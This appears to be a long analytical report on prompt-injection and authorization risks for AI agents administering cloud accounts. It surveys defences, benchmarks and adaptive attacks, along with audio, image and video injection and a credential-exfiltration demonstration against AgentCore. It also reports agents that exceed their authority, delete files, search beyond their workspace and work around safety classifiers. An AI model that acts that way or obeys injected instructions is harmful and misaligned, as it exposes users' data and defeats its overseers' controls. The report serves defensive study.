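Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI generated examples in which a low-ranked message, such as a web page or a tool result, conflicts with a higher-ranked one from the user or the application developer. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to these as if the low-ranked instruction were absent. They also trained it to follow low-ranked instructions that agree with the higher ones, since a model that ignored everything below the top level would be of little use. The trained model also resisted some kinds of attack that were not in its training examples.

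Another method marks the untrusted text before the model reads it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft called their version "spotlighting" in a 2024 paper. The application puts boundaries around a document, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text, and tells the model to treat the marked text only as information. In their tests, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to under 2%. These marks are more text in the same sequence, unlike the origin labels that Zhang, Huang and Gu attach to each token's embedding, and the model still has to follow the instruction about them.

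Detectors screen a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's published report on the model's tests and risks, describes both kinds of screening. In many of Anthropic's products, detectors called probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. In auto mode, now the default permission mode of Claude Code, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

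Anthropic points out that an attack must get past both layers. How much protection the second layer adds depends on whether the two miss the same attacks. If each layer misses 5% of attacks, 0.25% get past both when the misses are unrelated, and up to 5% do when the misses overlap.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose the invented company receives 10,000 tickets a month, 5 of them hostile, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would then review about 100 harmless tickets to find at most 5 attacks. They could save time by setting the detector to flag fewer tickets, but it would probably miss more attacks.

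### What the developers report

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, in coding, tool use, browsing, and operating a computer through its graphical interface. The model matched or improved on its predecessor, Fable 5, in all four settings. It also achieved Anthropic's best result so far on a 37-scenario benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that organises public attack contests. In these scenarios, the attacker attempts irreversible harm, such as destroying data or moving money. The earlier Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had already achieved what Anthropic called the best result yet seen on Gray Swan's injection benchmark.

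These tests partly measure the safeguards around the model. When one of Anthropic's blocking classifiers intervenes, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in place of Fable 5.1, and the injection tests include this switch. A developer who uses the same model with different safeguards may therefore see different results.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The 0.41% is probably a rate per attempt, because a nonzero share of scenarios that small would require a test with more than 240 scenarios. If so, and if attempts were independent, an attacker with 200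 attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

Figures for an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how far such a calculation can mislead. VentureBeat took them from the model's system card of February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

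If those attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 98% after 20 attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The observed 78.6% implies that every attempt failed in some scenarios, while early attempts succeeded in others. Both percentages would also fit a test with only 14 scenarios, in which attacks succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. Each scenario in such a test would change the result by about seven percentage points.

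For a company choosing where to use an agent, the gap between the coding and graphical interface results is more informative than either figure, because the model was the same in both. An assistant that calls AWS through an MCP server may resemble the coding case, and one that clicks through the web console resembles the graphical interface case, so a score in one setting shouldn't reassure the company about the other.

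OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's results are consistent with this, and they compare models from the three leading developers on the same test. The table shows some of these results, from five runs per case at medium reasoning effort, with 95% margins of error.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate in FrontierBreach |
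|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% (±5.1) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% (±6.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% (±7.1) |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% (±4.0) |

Among the top four, each model differs from the next by less than their combined margins, so adjacent models could swap ranks if the test were repeated. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is larger than their combined margins, and the gap between all four and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance. Newer releases aren't always more robust, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3.

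Fable 5.2's 10% isn't directly comparable to Fable 5's 0.41% in coding, because the tasks and attacks are different. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its benchmark's high attack success rates against every provider's leading models, so it had reason to look for attacks that work. Its percentages are useful for comparing models on that set of attacks, but they don't estimate how often an average hostile ticket would succeed.

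### When attackers can adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the paper that made Willison more doubtful, tested 12 published defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote it, and the team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences covered training, marking and detection, and a few were aimed at jailbreaks instead of injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and his co-authors adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the rate above 90% for most. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, in which people defeated every defence they were given.

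The two sets of results can both be correct, because they measure different quantities. Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a given defence. A static test takes a fixed set S of attacks and reports their average,

static rate = (1/|S|) Σ_{a∈S} s(a).

An adaptive attacker looks for the best attack within reach. If F is the set of attacks that the attacker can find with the time and money available, the result is close to

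adaptive rate = max_{a∈F} s(a).

If a defence completely stops 99 of 100 known attacks, its static rate can be only 1% while an attacker who finds the remaining attack succeeds every time. Developers can also lower the static rate by training on attacks like those in S, but this may leave some other attack in F as effective as before. The fixed set also goes out of date. PromptArmor criticises older benchmarks for this, and its own benchmark will in time have the same problem.

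The results of adaptive tests depend on the testers' skill and budget, so a low attack success rate may only mean that they gave up too soon. A high rate may mean that they had more feedback than a real attacker would get. Natanzi and Tang distinguish an adversary who can submit many queries and learn from the responses from one who only controls outside content, such as a ticket. Someone who files a ticket with the invented company might see only a polite reply, without learning which buckets the assistant considered. But if the company uses a publicly available model, that person can rehearse against the same model elsewhere, leaving only the company's own safeguards unfamiliar.

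*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public red-teaming contest, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. The contest covered 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 60,000 policy violations, or about one for every 30 attempts. The organisers then turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark. Nearly all the models they tested with it showed most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

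A later contest focused on indirect injection and also required attackers to hide the harmful action from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, with 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants chose which attacks to submit, and the total includes their failed practice attempts, so a skilled attacker's success rate was probably higher than these averages.

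Gray Swan based its current 37 scenarios on attacks from its public contests, which are a better source than attacks that researchers invent on their own. Once the set is fixed, though, developers can optimize for it as they can for any other static test.

### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody is trying to trick it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often this happens. The team, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised. They expanded these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, software development and finance. Each task has what they call an authorization contract,

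A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C the criteria for completing it and O a list of actions outside the assignment. A run counts as overstepping if the agent performs at least one action in O, whether or not the action does any harm. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. One agent posted a reply through the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix. That run counts as both complete and out of authorization.

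For the engineer's request, C would be removing the 6 unused buckets. O might include deleting the tax records or changing who can read the remaining buckets. The execution role could permit all of these actions because it defines what AWS will accept, while the contract describes what the engineer asked for.

The simulated environment deliberately leaves the actions in O possible. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses proposals that go too far, but never volunteers where the limit is. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to its tools and keep it working in a loop. This gave 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs. A human labelled 100 of them without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it in 97 on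 whether the agent had overstepped.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. The average includes some runs with an attacker, because 2 of the benchmark's 14 kinds of pressure are malicious. The other 12 are ordinary features of work, such as a vaguely worded scope.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% under a malicious injection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their instructions. The results fit this explanation, but every model faced the same prepared injections. An attacker who adapted might well have made overstepping more common under injection than under ordinary pressure.

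Being good at their tasks didn't keep the agents from overstepping. Three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, yet 19.1% of all completed runs included an overstep. More reasoning left the overall rate almost unchanged, at 19.1% compared with 19.3%. In another 91 pairs, the agents overstepped only slightly less when the forbidden action caused direct harm (17.9% of runs) than when it didn't (20.8%), and that difference could be chance.

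In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent listed the running programs and read the machine's environment variables. It then searched folders outside the workspace, opened a private finance file there and used up its allowed steps. On an engineer's laptop, environment variables often hold cloud credentials, so the same search could have exposed the keys to an AWS account.

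Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and area of work. It may still overstate the benefit of asking, because an agent is more likely to ask when a task makes its limits obvious, and those tasks may be easier to keep within bounds. Running the same tasks with and without a rule that the agent must ask would measure that benefit more reliably.

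Coding agents showed similar behaviour in an earlier study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Qu's team gave agents harmless requests and checked whether they did more than they were asked. Their leading example is a cleanup job, like the engineer's request to delete unused storage. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file it found, including the only copy of a production credentials file.

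### From a simulated account to a real one

Zhang and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each task contains a pressure to do so. If one in 50 of the engineer's requests contained such a pressure, and the assistant overstepped in 19.2% of those, it would overstep about four times in 1,000 requests. Nobody knows what share of real cloud requests contain such a pressure. The benchmark can't show this, just as an injection benchmark with a hostile ticket in every task can't show how many real tickets are hostile.

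The permissions also differ, because AuthorizationBench, the Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon team's test, uses no access controls to stop the forbidden actions. Its rates are therefore most relevant to an agent with a broad execution role. If the agent's role allowed it to delete only the 6 unused buckets, it might still attempt the same wrong deletion, but AWS would block it.

Its tasks are also short, with a five-minute deadline for each run. An assistant that manages an account for weeks has more opportunities to drift from its instructions, and it accumulates notes and old tickets. The researchers list long tasks as future work.

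Small changes to a simulation can move the result from one extreme to the other. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded its scope in all 52 runs of one condition. In that condition, agents competed, and the prompt listed the forbidden action among the options and stated the payoff. When the prompt didn't list the action, no model took it. A company that connects its assistant to an MCP server offering 15,000 operations resembles the first condition more than the second, but it would be rash to assume either rate applies to a real account.

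A score of zero needs particular care. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^{1/n}

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about 26% for 10 runs and 1.5% for 200. An assistant that handled 10,000 hostile tickets a year at a true rate of 1.5% would obey 150 of them.

Simulations are better for comparisons because researchers can give two models the same account and tickets, or run one model with and without a detector. Researchers can also let an agent delete everything in the account and then restore it. A failure in a simulation is strong evidence that the model can fail the same way with real tools, because it receives similar text and emits the same kind of tool call.

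Results from monitoring real use can look far more reassuring than those from experiments, but the two are hard to compare. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored internally. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. A completion is a single response from the model, and one cloud task may take a hundred of them, so a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean such an event in almost 1% of tasks. The count also leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

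## Experiments with sound, images and video

A customer of the invented company can attach a voicemail or a screenshot to a support ticket, and the recording or picture can carry an instruction that nobody present notices. The engineer may also talk to the assistant in a room with other people, where someone can say aloud a clear command that they have no right to give. The two problems need different remedies, because software that strips hidden instructions out of a recording does not stop a colleague from telling the assistant to delete the archive.

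### Hidden commands in the years of speech recognisers

Researchers began hiding commands in sound when voice assistants still relied on speech recognisers, programs that only turn sound into text. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played noises that people could hear but mostly couldn't understand, and phones transcribed them as commands. A year later, in *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues sent commands as ultrasound, which people can't hear but ordinary microphones picked up as speech. Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so slightly that they sounded almost unchanged, yet Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser transcribed them as a sentence the researchers had chosen. The altered recordings worked as digital files but failed when played aloud.

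*Open, Sesame! Introducing Access Control to Voice Services* (Woszczyk, Lee and Demetriou, 2021) mentions an experiment in which a laser injected commands into a voice assistant from up to 110 metres away, across two buildings.

All these attacks produced a false transcript. Assistants of that time could match it only to a fixed set of functions, but an agent can turn it into any tool call that its execution role permits.

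### Models that take sound directly

Newer models process sound directly, without a separate transcript. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested whether background noise could make one of them, the open model Qwen2-Audio, output its wake phrase, alone or followed by an order to delete calendar events or send money. When given to the model as digital files, the noises succeeded in all ten tries in each of 12 settings.

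The team then played noises from a laptop, recorded them on an iPhone and gave the recordings to the model. Noises designed only for digital use never worked when replayed like this. One noise designed to survive playback worked in seven of ten tries, and another worked in all ten. Ten successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and the tries differed only in the randomness of the model's output, while the room and the phone stayed the same. The model had no tools, so success meant only that certain words appeared in its output.

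Noise can also do harm without containing a command. On 2,000 short clips of ordinary speech, the team's loudest noise raised the model's word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar loudness. An assistant that gets half the words in the engineer's sentence wrong might delete the wrong bucket.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings that a user gives to an assistant, such as a meeting to summarise. The attacker alters the recording without knowing what the user will ask. Across 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour, the average success rate on requests not used in preparing the attack was between 79% and 96%. These tests all used digital files.

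Three of the models could call tools for web search, downloads, a calendar and email. In the most demanding test, the altered recording had to make the model list the user's calendar and then email the contents. This worked in 95% of attempts against Ultravox, 83% against Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% against Voxtral-Mini, which often prompted the user to confirm before sending.

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral, and induced unauthorised tool calls in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. They had selected recordings that already worked on related open models, so these rates measure how well successful attacks transfer, not how often a first attempt would succeed. The method requires access to the internals of the target model or a close relative, so it is most limited when a provider publishes neither.

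The attack is less effective in a long recording. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against the smallest model, and altering 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%. A half-minute contribution to a long meeting could therefore be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Sound played while the user is speaking

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sounds that overlap with the user's own speech, as they would in an office. They mixed 2,160 attack recordings with ordinary requests and gave them to 11 models connected to simulated tools. The models followed the attacker in 49% of cases on average, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's low figure is weak evidence of security, because that model completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack. The study doesn't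 cover the newer models Google has since released.

The kind of sound mattered more than the model. Ultrasound succeeded in 82% of cases and speech in a foreign language in 72%, while whispering succeeded in only 6%. People in the room can hear foreign speech, but they won't recognise it as a command if none of them understands the language.

These attacks also disrupted the user's own request, which the models completed in 25% of cases with an attack and 76% without one. The engineer would often notice that something had gone wrong, though perhaps only after the deletion.

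When sound was played through the air, the success rate depended on the loudspeaker's position. At half a metre from the device, the rate was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it stood at a right angle. Foreign speech worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances of two to five metres.

The team then asked 20 volunteers to use a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial device, without telling them when attack sounds would play. Ultrasound attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In a separate demonstration, the phone shared its location and sent the link by text message. Of these audio experiments, only this one had a commercial device carry out the attacker's action itself. The volunteers all came from the researchers' laboratory and were aged 20 to 40, so the study can't establish how often people elsewhere would notice the attacks.

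### Pictures and screens

An image can contain text that a model reads but a person overlooks. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions embedded in photographs on GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The best configuration succeeded in up to 64% of attempts while keeping the text inconspicuous. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the instructions harder to see and reports better results than earlier methods against several closed models. Both studies judged the models' answers about images, not whether the models would take actions.

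Attacks through screenshots are closer to cloud work, because some agents operate a web console by processing screenshots and clicking. The attacker usually controls only part of the screen. In *MIRAGE* (2026), for example, the attacker could alter advertising slots and a merchant's content blocks. The test used stored screenshots, so no purchase took place, and it counted an attack as successful when the agent chose exactly the attacker's action and button.

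Attack success rates can differ between closely related models. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tested agents on five platforms, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task in 32% of cases on Amazon and 17% on the BBC's site. Its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, did so in 4% of cases on Amazon and none on the BBC's site. Agents that worked through a browser tool attempted the attacker's task in nearly every case on three of the platforms. Anthropic has replaced both models several times since, and its later tests, including the 200-attempt results for Opus 4.6, are a better guide to current risk.

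An attack can also change a model's output without having its full effect on the machine. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 600 cases from screenshot to executed action. The altered image changed the model's output as intended in 84.5% of cases. The attack was still working in 47.0% after software converted the output into an action, and it had its full effect in only 20.3%. An attack that produces the intended output can still fail because the command is malformed or the button has moved. This is a good reason not to use success rates from tests that check only the model's reply as estimates of how often attacks cause damage, such as deleted files.

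### Recorded and live video

In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared images, sound and video in one benchmark. They inserted written instructions into pictures and video clips, and spoken instructions into recordings, without trying to hide them. The table shows how often two undefended versions of Qwen2.5-Omni followed the instructions at least partly.

| Channel | Smaller model (3B) | Larger model (7B) |
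|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| Audio | 18.4% | 12.4% |
| Video | 29.0% | 18.7% |

The instructions in the test were only to produce a random string of characters, which makes success easy to check but is very different from a request to delete storage. The injection also made answers less accurate when the model didn't follow it. The smaller model correctly answered 61% of questions about clean recordings and 26% of those about attacked ones.

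Some attacks described as video injection are really text attacks. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) gives the example of altered YouTube transcripts, where the model may never process the video's images.

There is little evidence on live video. None of these experiments used a continuous camera feed or a screen shared during a conversation, even though consumer assistants offer both. Tests on still images are relevant because software typically samples frames from the video. At one frame per second, a notification that stays on the engineer's screen for five seconds would appear in about five frames. But a live model also receives the user's speech and many harmless frames, and nobody has established whether these make the injected text less effective or give it more chances to work.

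The experiments also differ in how much of an agent they included.

| Experiment | Input | Furthest point tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Audio files, sound through the air | The model's reply |
| Chen and colleagues | Audio files | Calls to search, download, calendar and email tools |
| *Piggybacking on Perception* | Sound mixed with speech, some through the air | Simulated tool calls, and real actions on one phone |
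| Nagaraja and colleagues | Photographs | The model's reply |
| *MIRAGE* | Stored screenshots | The chosen action and button |
| *AgentHijack* | Screenshots | Actions in a test environment |
| Hong and colleagues | Images, audio and video clips | The model's reply |

None of these experiments connected a model to tools for administering a cloud account. Microsoft and Mistral host the commercial agents that Chen and colleagues attacked, but that test used the same four everyday tools. A spoken injection that triggers an email could plausibly trigger a bucket deletion, since both are tool calls, but none of the experiments measured how often it would.

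### Defences and what they cost

Processing a recording before it reaches the model can destroy a hidden command while leaving the speech usable. When Sadasivan and colleagues compressed their attack sounds and restored them, the versions recorded through the air stopped working at every setting. The original files still worked only at the lightest compression, and then in half of the tries. The team expects attackers who know about the compression to find ways around it, and it didn't measure the effect on ordinary speech. Hong and colleagues tested a cruder method, adding noise, which stopped every audio attack on the smaller model but reduced its accuracy on clean recordings from 61% to 35%.

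Warning the model takes little effort but is unreliable. In Hong and colleagues' video tests, a protective system prompt raised the share of injections that the smaller model followed from 29% to 38%. Chen and colleagues gave a model examples of attacks to watch for, which reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to compare its own reply with the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases.

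Another approach, WaveGuard, was designed for speech recognisers. It transcribes a recording before and after a mild distortion and compares the two texts. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times, while the transcript of a hidden command tends to change. Models that answer speech instead of transcribing it give no transcripts to compare, so Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities behind the model's output. They scored each version of the detector by the chance that it ranks a random attacked recording above a random clean one. Every version scored below 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5.

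A detector that looked inside the model worked better. It measured how strongly the model's attention favoured the recording over the user's request, and it caught 93% of attacks. When the researchers adapted the attack to avoid the detector, it caught 69%, and the adaptation lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points. A company that rents a closed model can't install such a detector itself.

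Liu, Li and colleagues built a defence that needs no access to the model. It separates overlapping sounds, checks whether they seem to come from different speakers, and transcribes the quieter one. If that transcript contains meaningful speech from a second voice, the system blocks the request. The average success rate of attacks using foreign speech fell from 72% to 29%, and that of attacks using ultrasound fell from 82% to 34%.

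In tests with 200 harmless requests per type of background noise, the defence wrongly blocked none with station noise, 28 with cafeteria noise and 70 with office meeting noise. If the engineer made 20 requests during meetings, about seven would fail or need repeating. The defence is also less reliable when the attacker replays or clones the user's own voice, because it looks for a different speaker.

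Training gave the best combination of low attack success and high accuracy in these tests. Hong and colleagues trained a model to respond to an attacked clip as the original model would if the injected part were blank. The recorded attack success rate fell to zero in all three channels, and accuracy on attacked audio rose from 26% to 60%, almost the level for clean audio. However, the tests used the same attacks against every defence, so an attacker who adapts to this one might do better.

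### Why the assistant may not know who is speaking

Even a model that ignores every hidden instruction must determine whose open instructions to follow. Software that transcribes speech first usually discards the sound of the voice, so the model receives the same words whether the engineer or a visitor spoke them. A model that takes sound directly receives the voice but may have no verified sample to compare it with. The cloud provider can't identify the speaker either. If the engineer has signed in on a laptop, AWS receives the engineer's credentials no matter who talks to the laptop.

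Software can try to ignore speech that isn't meant for the assistant. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio agents, points out that such filters neither authenticate the speaker nor establish whether that person may trigger the action. Another survey, *Voice Agents* (2026), states, "Recognition is evidence about who spoke; it is not authorization to act." For example, an intern whose voice the system recognises may still have no right to delete a storage bucket.

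*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply such rules in a conversation with several people. In one group of cases, somebody asks for an action that another speaker controls. The model should act if that speaker has approved the action, refuse if they have refused it, and check with them if they haven't decided. On 96 English cases, GPT Realtime 2.1 met every requirement in 86.5% at its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.0%, and the open model Qwen3-Omni-30B in 63.5%. A failure could also mean refusing an approved action, so the failure rates don't measure how often models obeyed the wrong person. The tool calls were simulated.

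Better audio processing would fix only some of these errors. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with a transcript that labelled each speaker correctly, two Gemini models still failed 10–22% of cases about authority and confidentiality. Even with the transcript, open models went ahead in 33% of cases where the person in charge had never stated a view. A company could avoid that error by checking the labelled speaker's permissions in software outside the model.

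Models also respond when nobody has spoken to them. In probes that stopped a conversation before anyone addressed the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 21.5% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48.2%. In a meeting about old storage, such an assistant could treat a suggestion as a request.

Using a speaker's voice to control access to private information gives similar results. In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one person tell a model a secret, then had either that person or someone else ask for it. Most open models did no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right decision in 76% of English cases, compared with 88% for a text model given perfect speaker labels. Special training raised one open model's accuracy from about 50% to 84%, but it fell to 78% when the voices sounded similar. The benchmark did not test anything beyond the model's reply.

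Wang and colleagues reject separate permission checks for shared home assistants because these would require every speaker to register or would isolate users' histories from one another. This objection is weaker for a company, which already registers its employees and wants to keep their permissions separate.

### The design of "Open, Sesame!"

Woszczyk and colleagues built such an external check for smart homes. Their system, Sesame, transcribes a command on a local device, and a small language model classifies which function the command would use, such as a lamp or a door lock. If a policy marks that function as sensitive, Sesame requests confirmation in a phone app; otherwise the command proceeds. A stranger could turn on the lights but would need the owner's phone to open the door.

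Sesame checks identity through a channel that sound can't reach instead of trying to recognise the speaker, so even a perfect recording of the owner's voice doesn't open the lock. This protection depends on classifying the command correctly. The researchers tested this by playing computer-generated commands from a laptop to a phone running the system. Among commands for functions they considered sensitive, it correctly classified 90% using Google Home's categories but only 70% using Alexa's. Up to 30% of sensitive Alexa commands might therefore have gone through without confirmation, though the share would be lower if the system mistook some of them for other sensitive functions.

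The smallest version took an average of 362 milliseconds per command. The evaluation measured classification and speed but did not include playing hidden commands or testing the confirmation step with users. If Sesame and the assistant used different speech recognisers, a hidden command might produce a harmless transcript in one and a dangerous transcript in the other.

One part of this design is easier with cloud agents, because a policy engine receives a tool call that names the operation and the bucket, whereas Sesame has to infer the function from words. The engine can require confirmation for every deletion, however the request was worded or spoken, but it can't check whether the engineer meant that bucket.

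### Cloned voices

Speaker verification tries to prove identity from the voice itself. The system stores a numerical description v of the owner's voice, compares each new recording x with it, and accepts the speaker if

s(x, v) ≥ τ,

where s is a similarity score and τ a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often, for instance when the owner has a cold. Voice cloning attacks the score directly. If cloned speech scores about as high as the owner's real speech, no threshold can separate them.

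Errors in voice recognition can expose personal data even when nobody has cloned a voice. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) describes an assistant that releases personal memories only when the voice score reaches 0.489. In one comparison, the assistant accepted the wrong user 116 times with one method of maintaining the voice records and never with another, called Gated Update.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists physical attacks on speaker verifiers from 2019 and 2023. In the 2023 study, Bilika and colleagues had volunteers train two popular assistants to recognise them, then played synthesised commands in the volunteers' voices. More than 30% of the attempts succeeded, and more than half of the volunteers were successfully imitated at least once. Voice cloning has since become routine enough that Xiong and colleagues used 96 cloned voices just to produce their test conversations.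 The success rate may be higher or lower now, since verifiers have changed too, but 30% is far too high for a voice match alone to authorise a deletion.

### Lookalike apps and misheard names

A request can also go wrong when the speaker is genuine and the recording contains nothing hidden. Voice assistants open many apps by name, and names can sound alike. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues ran 11,460 recordings of spoken English words through Alexa and found that it misheard some of them consistently. An attacker who publishes an app under the misheard name can receive requests meant for the real one. Verifying the speaker wouldn't prevent this, because the request comes from the right person.

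The same confusion can affect tools and resources in a cloud account. If the invented company has buckets called "billing-archive" and "building-archive", the engineer may ask the assistant to delete one and lose the other, even with no attacker involved. An administrator can keep out lookalike tools by allowing only approved MCP servers, identified by address instead of spoken name. Before deleting a bucket, the assistant can show its exact name on screen, because "billing" and "building" are easier to tell apart in writing than in speech.

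## Researchers' demonstrations against live cloud platforms

Security researchers have attacked agents running under default roles on live platforms that companies use. In the most detailed case, from October 2026, one chat message to a public agent on AWS could expose the other agents in the same account and region.

### What a disclosure can prove

Researchers who find a flaw in a commercial product usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the vendor and allowing time for a fix before publishing. They commonly allow ninety days, though many cases take longer. The vendor may repair the flaw and list it in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or reply that the product works as intended. Researchers normally test in their own accounts, against agents and data they have set up themselves.

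Flaws in cloud services leave less public evidence than flaws in installed software. Vendors of installed software announce flaws so that customers know to install the update. A cloud provider can repair its service without telling anyone. Outsiders then cannot repeat the test on the old version, so the researchers' account and the vendor's reply may be the only evidence left.

A successful demonstration proves that an attack path existed under the settings tested, but not how many customers had those settings. Suppose 10,000 accounts run agents on a platform, and an attack needs a public agent (20% of accounts), a tool that can send requests to any address (half of those) and an unchanged default role (40% of accounts meeting the first two conditions). The attack would work against 400 accounts. If only 5%, rather than 40%, had kept the default role, it would work against 50. These percentages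 are invented, and only the provider could supply the real ones.

Changing one setting can also make a working attack fail. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, attacked a sample application from an AWS workshop in which a supervising agent directs three others. AWS suggested switching on a filter built into Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and Unit 42 confirmed that the filter could stop all the attacks. Attacks designed to get around the filter might still succeed, since adaptive attacks of this kind have beaten most published defences.

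### How a chat gave away credentials

On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, published an attack it called AgentCorruption. The attack targeted Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports that the publication coincided with a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto.

AgentCore keeps customers and sessions apart by giving each user session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files, which it deletes when the session ends. But an agent also needs credentials to use other AWS services. A metadata service inside the microVM issues temporary credentials for the agent's execution role. AWS warns in *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials."

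*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a ready-made tool for sending web requests. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. An agent with a command shell did the same. Zenity blamed the platform instead of the tools, because anything that could send network traffic from the microVM could reach the metadata service.

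This was a direct injection. An employee gains little from one when the assistant runs under the employee's own role, but here the person in the chat could be a stranger with no AWS identity, while the agent had a role in the company's account. The injection therefore let the stranger do anything the role allowed. Zenity's demonstration doesn't measure how often a model would comply with such a request.

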